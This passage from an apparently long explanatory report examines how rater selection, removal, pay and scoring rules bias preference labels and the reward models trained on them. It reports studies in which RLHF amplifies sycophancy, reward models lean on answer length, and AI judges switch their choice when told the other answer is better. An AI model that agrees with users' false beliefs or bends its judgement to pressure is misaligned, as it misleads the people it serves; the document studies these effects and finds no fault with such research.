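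The Bradley-Terry model explains why such a label cannot teach the reward model about a fault that both answers share. Suppose both answers cite an invented source, which ought to lower each score by f, and that their scores would otherwise be a and b. The reward gap is

r(A) − r(B) = (a − f) − (b − f) = a − b

When both answers invent a source, the penalty f cancels out of the comparison, so even thousands of perfect judgments contain no information about how bad that is. The reward model can learn this only from pairs where just one answer invents a source. If the rater prefers A because it is more polite, training on that label raises the reward for politeness but does not penalize the invented source.

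## How removing and replacing raters changes the pool

Rules for removing and replacing raters change whose labels go into the dataset, while deadlines and forced choices change how a rater labels a pair of answers.

### How an agreement rule shifts the labels

Suppose a client wants to know whether people prefer warm answers or plain ones. Among the raters it could recruit, 70% like warmth and choose the warmer answer 80% of the time. The other 30% like plainness and choose the warmer answer only 30% of the time. If everyone contributes equally, the share of labels that favour the warmer answer is

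0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The client then tests each rater on 20 pairs and keeps those who agree with the majority on at least 12. On every test pair, the majority prefers the warmer answer. By the binomial formula, about 99% of the raters who like warmth pass, compared with about 0.5% of those who like plainness. The remaining raters choose the warmer answer about 80% of the time instead of 65%, which roughly doubles the reward gap that a reward model would learn.

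Two raters judging the same pair agreed about 55% of the time before the test (0.65² + 0.35²) and agree about 68% of the time after it, although nobody is reading more carefully. To the client, the higher agreement looks like an improvement.

The client now needs replacement raters. If it recruits them from the same population and doesn't test them, the share favouring the warmer answer falls back to about 75%. If it tests them too and keeps recruiting until every place is full, the share returns to 80%.

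These figures are assumptions, and real raters don't fall into two neat groups. But the same thing can happen wherever a rule for keeping raters is related to what they like.

### Entry tests

A client can select raters before they produce any labels that count. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI compared raters' choices with its researchers' choices instead of the majority's, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Selecting raters this way can move the pool in either direction. If the researchers in the example preferred the plainer answer on all 20 test pairs, almost nobody who likes warmth would reach 75% agreement, but about 42% of those who like plainness would. This pool would choose the warmer answer only 30% of the time. A soft cut-off allows exceptions, so its effect would be milder.

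Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method in the same year. They spot-checked raters' writing rather than filtering raters by the quality of their labels, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the chatbot would also be better judges of its answers. They did ban a few raters who produced very poor data. They looked mainly at their most prolific workers and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hoped that a diverse crowd would give as much value for money as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

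Spot-checks of writing favour fluent writers, and looking only at prolific workers favours people with time to do many tasks. The spot-checks don't directly penalise anyone for liking plain answers, but both groups may have different tastes from most users. A good writer, for example, might mind a clumsy sentence more.

Anthropic also limited its Mechanical Turk recruitment to US-based workers with the platform's Master's qualification. It had tried the general and international workforce and found the data considerably worse, though only from spot-checks. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) thought this qualification requirement was biased and largely ineffective. They also reported frequently lying on demographic questions, so recruiting by self-reported background may not produce the intended pool.

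Both laboratories may have changed their practices since 2022. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI systems that judge chatbot answers, describes a more recent entry test for preference labels. Its researchers recruited people on Prolific who had an approval rate of at least 99%, spoke fluent English and held a bachelor's degree. Candidates then judged ten examples based on the study's guidelines, and the 21 people who scored above 80% went on to compare real pairs of answers.

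With ten examples, scoring above 80% means getting at least nine right, so a candidate who gets 80% of such examples right on average has only about a 38% chance of passing. The researchers reasonably wanted people who would understand and follow their guidelines, but the study then used these raters' choices as its measure of human preference. Graduates who pass a test on one set of guidelines may not prefer the same answers as other users.

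### Removal during a project

Some clients remove raters after seeing their labels. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), crowdworkers judged whether written explanations were acceptable. The researchers discarded a worker's labels if the worker had finished unreasonably fast, or if discarding them substantially raised agreement among the rest, and then had other people label the same items. This is a sensible way to find workers who click at random, but it also finds careful readers with unusual views. The researchers used many workers in each experiment to limit any one person's influence, which would also reduce the effect of each removal.

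The more recent *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, from International Business Times Australia, describes the instructions for reviewers who check whether other contractors on OpenAI's projects used AI to do the work. Reviewers may not use detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They must look for an overall pattern, with signs such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. They may not tell contractors why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

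Removing people who copy a chatbot's choices should make the labels more useful. Mercor says that it removes someone only after confirming that they used AI. But the signs of AI use listed in the instructions also fit some honest people, such as a fast reader with a repetitive style, and people who don't know why they are suspected can't easily defend themselves. The report gives no figures for mistaken removals, so the effect on the pool could be small.

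### Deactivated accounts and withheld pay

Under Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, a rater who breaks the rules may be removed from tasks, have their account disabled or face other restrictions. The rules cover every platform run by Scale AI, including Remotasks, an older site for simpler tasks.

According to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, the terms of service allow Outlier to pay only after verifying that a task was done correctly, and to delay or withhold pay while it investigates a violation. Outlier can also suspend or close an account at any time without notice. In an essay reported by the news site Infobae, Julián Posada, who studied platforms in Venezuela, notes that Outlier can close an account for any reason and that Remotasks had the same wording in its 2021 terms.

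A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier. He had earned $20 to $30 and was waiting for the money when he was told by email that he had breached the company's policy and his account was suspended. He said he received no proper explanation and no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about alleged wage theft but did not answer the specific ones, so it is unclear which rule he allegedly broke.

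The companies' explanations are fairly general. Outlier says its guidelines are meant to keep the platform respectful, safe and positive. Scale AI attributed the closure of Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024 to stronger security protocols and claimed to have given three weeks' notice. According to Infobae, Scale AI later acknowledged that operational errors had prevented the notices from reaching Kenyan workers. Protecting clients' data is a legitimate reason to close accounts, but closing a whole country's accounts removes careful raters as well as careless ones, and with them any tastes that are more common in that country.

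Deactivating a rater doesn't necessarily remove the rater's earlier labels. According to DeleteMe's summary of Outlier's terms, contributors' work automatically belongs to the company, so a client could presumably keep it. If the client in the example removed raters halfway through the project, replaced them with people who passed the test and kept all the earlier labels, about 72% of the dataset would favour the warmer answer.

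### Raters who leave on their own

Raters may also leave because they fear losing money or reputation. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments from 391 US workers about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. The comments show how workers tried to avoid having work rejected. Rejected work was the subject of 437 comments, but this count doesn't measure how much workers worried about rejection in general, because most of the 437 came from two of the eight discussion topics that were specifically about it.

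Many workers avoided clients who were new to the platform or had no reviews from other workers. They preferred short, simple tasks with clear standards. One said it was rough to spend 25 minutes on a task and have it rejected for a simple reason. Another sometimes abandoned tasks that took too long for the pay, even though this meant losing the time already spent.

Workers could spread news of a problem quickly. When McInnis and colleagues accidentally introduced a fault into their task, 36 workers emailed them within minutes, and the researchers' ratings on the review site Turkopticon fell sharply. The researchers turned off the task and replied to everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before. A client that ignored such emails might have lost its most cautious workers without rejecting anyone's work.

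The comments covered all kinds of work on Mechanical Turk, but comparing two long chatbot answers takes time and often lacks a clear standard, both of which these workers disliked. The risk of losing pay is also greater for raters with unusual tastes. Suppose a comparison takes 25 minutes and pays $5, or $12 an hour, and the client rejects labels that differ from the majority's. A rater with common tastes who expects to lose 5% of the fees would earn $11.40 an hour, while one with unusual tastes who expects to lose 30% would earn $8.40. If both can get reliable work elsewhere at $10 an hour, only the rater with common tastes stays.

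The client never sees the labels these people would have produced, so it can't measure the change from its own data. The change might also be harmless or helpful, because careless workers have reason to avoid strict clients too. We can't tell from workers' comments whether careful or careless workers leave more often. At a managed contractor, employees can't choose among clients, so they would have to resign to avoid a project.

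### When a new team takes over

A client can replace a whole team without judging anyone's work, for example by moving a project to a cheaper contractor. Infobae reports that a designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under a different name at $16 an hour. This was not preference labelling, but a pay cut would change the pool in any kind of labelling. People with better alternatives are the most likely to leave, and they may differ from those who stay in education, location or taste.

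Suppose only 40% of a new team likes warmth and 60% likes plainness. The share of labels favouring the warmer answer would fall from 65% to 50%. A developer who didn't know the team had changed might conclude that the chatbot's warm answers had become worse.

The raters who supplied Anthropic's preference labels changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected that rater quality had improved over time. They warned that this made it harder to judge whether regular retraining had improved the chatbot. They also found that the models' ratings were closer together than in an earlier experiment, and suggested a change in the raters as one possible reason. Because they had changed how the models generated text too, the share due to the raters is unknown.

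Replacements may differ from the original team even if the client recruits them in the same way. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), people recruited through Prolific learned to mark paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later spent longer on the training and were less likely to pass its quality checks, possibly because the most eager and capable people respond first. A client that keeps removing and replacing raters may therefore have to choose from weaker candidates each time.

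The newer expert marketplaces replace raters on a much larger scale. Posada describes an industry that used to send labelling to countries with cheap labour and now recruits doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. According to Infobae, Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors to evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Doctors should be much better at noticing that two medicines are unsafe together, but they may be worse at judging whether a patient would understand the answer.

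### How much removal changes the results

The effect of a removal on an average can be calculated from two things, the share of labels that the removed raters supplied and how different those labels were:

change in the average = s × (K − R)

Removing raters changes the average by s(K − R), where s is the share of labels from the removed raters, K is the average among the raters who stay, and R is the average among those removed. If the two groups differ by 20 percentage points, removing 5% of the labels changes the average by one point, and removing half of the labels changes it by ten.

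The largest measured effect comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who reported that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Their data were harmfulness ratings rather than preference labels, and came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Details in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix suggest a smaller effect.

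The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew panels of five people and recorded whether the majority rated a request above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure appears to come from adding these counts, which gives 28 of the 150 verdicts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half would change only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

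The 13.2-point shift in average ratings that Li and colleagues reported is the difference between the averages of the two halves (K − R in the formula). If the halves are equal in size, removing one changes the overall average by half as much, or 6.6 points. These changes are still substantial, but they deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small shift can reverse a verdict. A more typical set of requests would probably show fewer reversals.

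The measure of inconsistency may also have classified some careful people as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. But the requests in a theme can range from nearly harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 varies more than someone who rates both 90, and may be the more careful reader. This could partly explain why the more consistent raters were also stricter.

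A client might not notice such a change by looking at information about the raters. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings, but personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits were of little use for predicting which raters were inconsistent. Removing the less consistent half could therefore make the pool stricter while leaving its mix of ages and political views nearly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

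Other studies found much smaller effects. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) compared a new and an older measure of how well search tools rank documents, in 185 cases where only one of the measures favoured the tool that human annotators preferred. The new measure agreed with the annotators in 72.4% of the cases. When the researchers included 14 reviews from an annotator they had excluded, the figure became 72.3%.

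This is reassuring about one exclusion, but a small change was likely under these conditions. The 14 reviews were only about 1.5% of the total, and three people reviewed each case, so one person's opinion mattered only if it changed the majority. Anthropic's most prolific workers, by contrast, each supplied about 4% of the labels on average, and only one rater judged each pair. Replacing one such worker who likes plain answers with one who likes warm ones would raise the share of labels favouring the warmer answer by about two percentage points.

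*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found little change after removing a few suspicious respondents from a text-classification study. The researchers dropped people who gave the same answer to all 20 texts or had low scores on an automated check for bots, cutting the sample from 165 to 156. The estimated effect of better instructions on disagreement stayed between 0.117 and 0.131, whichever respondents they excluded. Again, removing nine people out of 165 could not change an average much unless their answers were very unusual.

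For *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), 60 Mechanical Turk workers compared AI-generated images. They estimated how likely people were to prefer image X to image Y, and Y to X, two probabilities that should add up to one. The researchers then removed workers who showed a poor understanding of probability. The differences between the image generators grew, because the remaining workers were more certain of their preferences, but none reversed. The test had this effect even though it did not require workers to agree with the majority.

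### Careless raters and careful dissenters

These changes aren't necessarily improvements, because an agreement score can't reliably tell a careless rater from a careful one with unusual tastes. In the example with warm and plain answers, a rater who flips a coin without reading the answers agrees with the majority half the time and has about a 25% chance of passing the test. A careful rater who prefers plain answers has about a 0.5% chance.

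A rater who disagrees with the majority only about tone can have the same agreement score as one who answers at random. Suppose she judges 100 pairs, half of which differ in accuracy and half in tone. If she agrees with the majority on all the accuracy pairs and none of the tone pairs, her score is 50%, which is also the expected score of someone flipping a coin. The client can tell the two raters apart only by looking at each kind of pair separately.

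Researchers who collect judgements about emotions have the same problem. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers what emotions people in video clips were expressing through their body movements. They note that labels may be inconsistent because some workers just want the money, or because people naturally perceive emotions differently. To control quality, they used a statistical model that estimates both a worker's reliability and how regular the worker's responses are, so it can allow for natural variation instead of treating every disagreement as carelessness. The approach may suit preference labels, since preferences also lack a certain right answer, but the study did not test it on them.

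Repeated pairs are another way to separate careless raters from dissenters. Suppose a client repeats 20 pairs and requires a rater to make the same choice on at least 15. A rater who chooses at random has about a 2% chance of passing, while one who makes the same choice 85% of the time has a 93% chance, whether or not the majority agrees with them.

Real preferences may be too unstable for such a strict test. A rater who repeats 74% of their choices, the rate for strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would pass about 58% of the time. Repeating pairs on the same day would probably give higher rates, but raters might just remember what they chose.

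The test also misses careless raters who always pick the longer answer, because their labels would be identical to those of someone who reads both answers and prefers the longer one each time.

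## How biased labels change a reward model

Coin flips, removals and guesses about a reviewer all change the share of labels that favour an answer, and the reward model learns its scores from that share. The table shows how the reward gap changes in three invented cases. The gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of labels favouring answer A. The figures for the agreement test come from the earlier example of raters who like warm or plain answers.

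| What changes the labels | Share of labels favouring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels are coin flips | 0.80 → 0.71 | 1.39 → 0.90 |
| An agreement test removes raters with minority tastes | 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 1.39 |
| Half of A's supporters expect the reviewer to prefer B | 0.80 → 0.40 | 1.39 → −0.41 |

When some raters flip coins, answer A still scores higher, as the careful-or-coin-flip model predicts, but its lead shrinks by about a third. The gap between two answers' scores shrinks most when careful raters strongly prefer one of them. Even if every careful rater prefers A, only 85% of the labels can favour it, which limits the gap to about 1.7. The reward model would then understate how much worse a dangerous answer is than a dull one.

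An agreement test can also reverse which answer the reward model scores higher. When the client in the earlier example tested raters against its own preference for plain answers, the share choosing the warmer answer fell to 0.30, which gives a reward gap of −0.85.

In the last case, 80 of 100 raters prefer A, but 40 of them choose B because avoiding a mismatch with the reviewer matters more to them than answering honestly. The reward model then scores B higher, although only 20 raters prefer it. This happens whenever more than 30 of the 80 switch.

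The same change in the labels can affect pairs differently. If the share of raters who prefer A rises by three percentage points, the reward gap increases by 0.12 when the raters were evenly split and by 0.39 when 90% of them preferred A. But near an even split, a small change can decide which answer scores higher.

### Stressed raters and shared conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same formula to work out what would happen if stress changed raters' choices. They suggest that people under sustained stress may come to favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay advice. They expect this effect mainly on prompts about topics like grief and loneliness, and little or no effect on factual questions.

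In their framework, f is the share of labels that raters produce under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability that a rater chooses the validating answer. The average shift across the dataset is f × δ. If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points, the average shift is 3 points. For a pair on which raters would otherwise split evenly, the share choosing the validating answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward gap between the two answers rises from 0 to 0.12.

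Raters at the same vendor may share schedules, rules and upsetting material, so their labels may resemble one another more than those of unconnected people. A standard formula from survey research, the Kish design effect, shows how much information this costs:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ measures how strongly labels within a group are correlated. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 each give one label and the correlation is 0.1, D is 20.9 and the effective sample size is about 48. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 330.

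Correlation leaves the average shift at 3 points but makes it harder to measure. Near an even split, the average of 1,000 independent labels typically varies by about 1.6 points by chance, while the average of 48 varies by about 7. A client looking for a 3-point shift could easily miss it or see one that isn't there.

The shift can grow when the developer trains the chatbot. If Δr is the change in the reward gap and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, then in the ideal case the odds of the favoured answer increase by a factor of

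exp(Δr / λ)

With a change of 0.12 and an assumed penalty strength of 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. If the chatbot would otherwise have written two answers equally often, it now writes the favoured one 77% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would write that answer 53% of the time, the same share as in the labels. A weaker penalty therefore amplifies the bias more. The amplification matters mainly for answers with similar scores. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a reward gap of 1.39 already multiplies the odds by about a million, so a further 0.12 makes no practical difference.

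Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their values for f, δ and ρ as illustrative and took no measurements from raters. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and testing whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material would require companies' private records. But the calculations apply to any shift that raters share, including one caused by a scoring rule, so they are useful even if the hypothesis about stress is wrong.

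### When training amplifies raters' bias

The effect on the chatbot also depends on what it tended to write before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) worked out when training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief.

Suppose a user says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Before this training, the chatbot would sometimes agree and sometimes correct the user. If training pushes only gently towards high scores, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. If it pushes hard, agreement may become more common even when most agreeing answers score poorly, as long as a few score exceptionally high.

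Shapira and colleagues trace these scores to raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. They average ln(P/(1 − P)) over these pairs, where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average.

This can fail to happen even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose there are ten possible corrections. Against nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but the tenth is so clear that 99% prefer the correction. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average is

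(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09

so gentle training would make agreement slightly less common. A few pairs with nearly unanimous choices can outweigh a mild preference across many others.

A chatbot that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little bias for training to amplify. If training multiplies the odds of agreement by 3.3, a chatbot that agreed 50% of the time will agree 77% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 3%.

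Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common when the reward model favoured agreement and less common when it favoured correction.

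These tests support the link between a reward model's bias and the answers it selects, but they don't show where the bias came from. Raters may like agreeable answers. They may also prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic's raters judged answers to their own prompts, but nobody has directly compared this with having someone else judge them.

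### Reward models trained on altered labels

Researchers have tested how reward models respond to bad labels by altering existing preference data rather than changing raters' working conditions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels, and trained reward models on the altered data. A coin flip matches the original label half the time, so swapping 10% of labels is equivalent to replacing 20% with coin flips.

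For a small model, the average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in this way, while a model 23 times larger reached that point at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of held-back pairs the model ranked correctly, changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced it by only 0.9 percentage points, and the small model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped. A client that checks only accuracy could therefore miss the damage.

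Accuracy can also fail to reveal a bias that the training and held-back labels share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that if the same raters produced both sets, both contain the same bias, so reproducing it raises the reward model's measured accuracy.

Wu's random swaps strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, an effect that the simple formula does not predict. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As the labels became less informative, the model apparently relied more on length. Careless raters might therefore produce a reward model that favours long answers even if the raters have no such preference.

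The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping 30% of labels at random made the small model reverse its ranking of about 20% of the test pairs, compared with a model trained on the original labels. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps reversed 23%, while swapping those on the 30% with the smallest gaps reversed 40%. Guesses about the client's taste, short deadlines and forced choices probably affect close pairs most, so experiments with random swaps may underestimate the harm from these problems. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports sharp falls in accuracy when the chance of a wrong label depended on the pair, though its models learned directly from the labels, without a separate reward model.

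*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and argues that noise in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of this noise may be honest disagreement among raters. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Wu measured the harm from adding errors to a dataset that already had many.

Graded labels may make a reward model more resistant to random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". When they replaced a quarter of the labels at random, the model performed about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Changing labels by one level also did little harm, with scores of 0.808 to 0.846, against 0.843 for the original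 labels. The researchers called these one-level changes systematic noise, but changing "slightly better" to "better" misstates how strong a preference is without favouring a particular kind of answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could resist bias from raters who share a preference for longer answers.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, added a shared bias to preference labels. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in another set to favour more sycophantic ones. They then tried to find the flipped labels with influence functions, which estimate how much each training label increases a reward model's errors on a set of trusted labels.

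This method was better at finding the biased labels than GPT-4o or a search for unusual pairs. However, it needed trusted labels chosen to expose the bias, such as 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. A client would have to suspect a particular bias before it could assemble such a set. Min and colleagues did not measure how strongly the reward model learned the bias.

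A reward model can also rely on a feature more heavily than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human and reward-model judgements of answers altered to add particular features. Even a modest link between a feature and the training labels could become a stronger preference in the reward model. If so, the size of a bias in the labels is only a rough guide to its size in the reward model.

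Reward models also fail to learn some of the raters' labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. Its agreement with the raters rose from 57% to 74%, so it still favoured the rejected answer in 26% of pairs. A version of GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed with them both times. Many of the labels the reward model failed to learn were therefore probably mistakes. This suggests that a reward model may not learn some random errors, but it would probably learn a bias that most raters share, because that bias would form a consistent pattern in the labels.

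Errors in a reward model can also affect which answers developers choose or train a chatbot to write. Wu used reward models trained on altered labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then judged the choices with the model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels had been swapped, which left no information in them, the choices were no better than random. Yet the model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a rising score is poor evidence that answers are improving.

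In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots with four reward models of similar size. The reward models ranked between 46% and 78% of pairs correctly on a test set that the team had cleaned with GPT-4's help. The chatbot trained with the most accurate reward model scored best on this set, at −7.5, compared with −8.5 for the one trained with the least accurate. The reward models also differed in other ways, so label quality may explain only part of the result.

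### Whether other data and training dilute the bias

Collecting more labels, even millions, reduces random error but doesn't reduce a bias that raters share, unless the added labels come from raters without that bias. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels it takes to reduce random error for one fairly close pair. Estimating the true share of preferences for one response to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the share and the confidence required. Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so having many similar pairs helps reduce this error.

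Filtering the data may not help either. Lin and colleagues got better reward models by keeping only pairs with large reward gaps, which are less affected by random error. But they calculated the gaps with a reward model trained on the same data. If that model had learned to favour longer answers, some pairs might pass the filter because one answer was much longer.

Using several vendors can reduce a bias if they don't all share it. Suppose four vendors supply equal numbers of labels, and only one has a shift, of 3 percentage points. The average shift is then 0.75 points, and at the same penalty strength, training multiplies the odds by about 1.35 instead of 3.3. But if the client makes all four vendors use the same scoring rule, raters at each may learn to favour the same answers, which would leave the full shift in place.

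Smaller groups of raters improve precision without changing this average. If the 1,000 raters worked in separate groups of 50 instead of 200, with the same correlation within each group, they would give the same precision as about 170 independent raters instead of 48.

Using AI to label answers removes the human raters, along with their deadlines and pay. Shapira and colleagues consider their results an argument for feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which could avoid copying raters' biases. But an AI judge can have its own biases, and having it judge more pairs does not average them out. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers using the constitution for Claude, a document that describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave. A reward model fitted to those choices rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it.

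An AI judge may also change its choice to match what someone else wants. Wu asked AI models to choose between answers, then told them the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested correctly, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Most of these models are now old, and a labelling system wouldn't normally argue with its judge, but a prompt that reveals which answer the client favours could have a similar effect.

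Biases can also pass from one model to another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o provided preference ratings for Tulu 3, a family of open models. If GPT-4o had learned a bias from its own raters, Tulu 3 could have acquired it without using any of those raters' labels. Labels from an AI judge therefore remove a shared human bias only if the judge doesn't have it too.

Later training might weaken or override a bias. In maths and programming, for example, developers can reward answers that a computer program has found correct, so a long, confident answer gets no reward if it is wrong. This can correct a shared bias on such tasks, but it gives little direct guidance on whether a condolence message is too gushing. It may also still depend partly on the earlier labels. In Tulu 3, the part of the system that predicted future rewards during this training started as a copy of a reward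 model trained on preference data.

Checkable answers can also contain errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable harm when 20% to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, and no safe level of error. This concerns factual answers, not preference labels, but it means later training needs its own reliable labels.

A developer can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. This could remove the effect of a shared bias without unbiased raters, but it requires a reliable way to detect the agreement. They have not tested their version of the penalty in training.

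Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier research in which two methods weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. The methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length mattered and raters preferred the longer answer. Preference labels don't show whether raters chose a longer answer because it was more complete or because they expected a reviewer to like it, so correcting for length can remove a real preference along with the bias.

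## Collecting preference labels with less distortion

Clients can also try to prevent distortion while they collect labels. Most remedies are based on theory or on evidence from other labelling tasks, and each addresses only some kinds of distortion.

### Asking the same rater twice

Repeating some pairs, known as a self-consistency check, can expose careless raters without penalising those with unusual tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* adds this check to the careful-or-coin-flip model. If η is again the share of pairs a rater judges carefully and δ is the share of carefully judged pairs on which the second choice is no better than a fresh guess, then

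P(same choice) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater who sees a pair again makes the same choice 95% of the time, and a rater who is careful 80% of the time does so 86% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 110 repeated pairs. Doing so by comparing their labels with an expert's takes nearly 6,000 checks on pairs where careful raters would split 73 to 27. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, 110 repeats add 11% to the cost of a week's labels, and the client doesn't need experts.

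The paper also tests the two methods on real preference datasets. To favour the experts, it compares the largest error that self-consistency checks could produce with the smallest that any expert check could achieve. Self-consistency checks still did better over a wide range of test sizes, most clearly on the PKU dataset, where most pairs are close. The comparison took the raters' behaviour from the model, even though the pairs were real.

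Careful raters may be less consistent than this assumes. If they repeat only 74% of their choices, the rate for strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the client needs about 950 repeats instead of 110. The advantage of repeats also depends on why raters split 73 to 27. Repeats are informative if each rater has a settled view and those views differ. If every rater wavers, a careful one will repeat only 61% of choices, the same rate at which they would match an expert.

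Self-consistency checks still miss a rater who always picks the longer answer. The influence functions that Min and colleagues tested could catch some of that rater's labels if the client already suspects a length bias. The computation is manageable because Min and colleagues compressed the record they needed for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

They also tried using the method to coach raters. In a simulation, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob weighted the qualities of an answer differently, and Bob used the influence scores to bring his weighting closer to hers. Such coaching suits only a client that wants raters to apply its own standard.

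### Making truth pay without a known answer

A careful rater can pass self-consistency checks while still reporting what the reviewer wants to hear. To address this, economists have designed scoring rules that compare raters with one another without simply rewarding agreement.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same short and long answers. The client knows from earlier work that such pairs come in two equally common kinds. On the first kind 90% of raters prefer the short answer, and on the second kind 60% do. Ana prefers the long answer. Her own taste is a clue that the pair is probably of the second kind, with a probability of 80%, so she expects Ben to choose the short answer with probability

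0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

If she had preferred the short answer, she would have put this probability at 0.78. Ben will probably choose the short one either way, so a bonus for matching him gives her a reason to lie.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. If she reports "long", the client forecasts a 66% chance that Ben will choose the short answer, and if she reports "short", it forecasts 78%. Her pay depends on how good the forecast was:

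pay = $10 × (1 − (b − f)²)

Here f is the forecast, and b is 1 if Ben chooses the short answer and 0 if he doesn't. Ana believes the true figure is 66%, so she expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, which produces that forecast.

| Rule | Ana honestly reports "long" | Ana reports "short" | Both always report "short" without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for matching Ben | $3.40 | $6.60 | $10.00 |
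| Peer prediction | $7.76 | $7.61 | $9.52 |
| $10 for matching Ben on this pair, minus $10 for matching his choice on another pair | $0.90 | −$0.90 | $0 |

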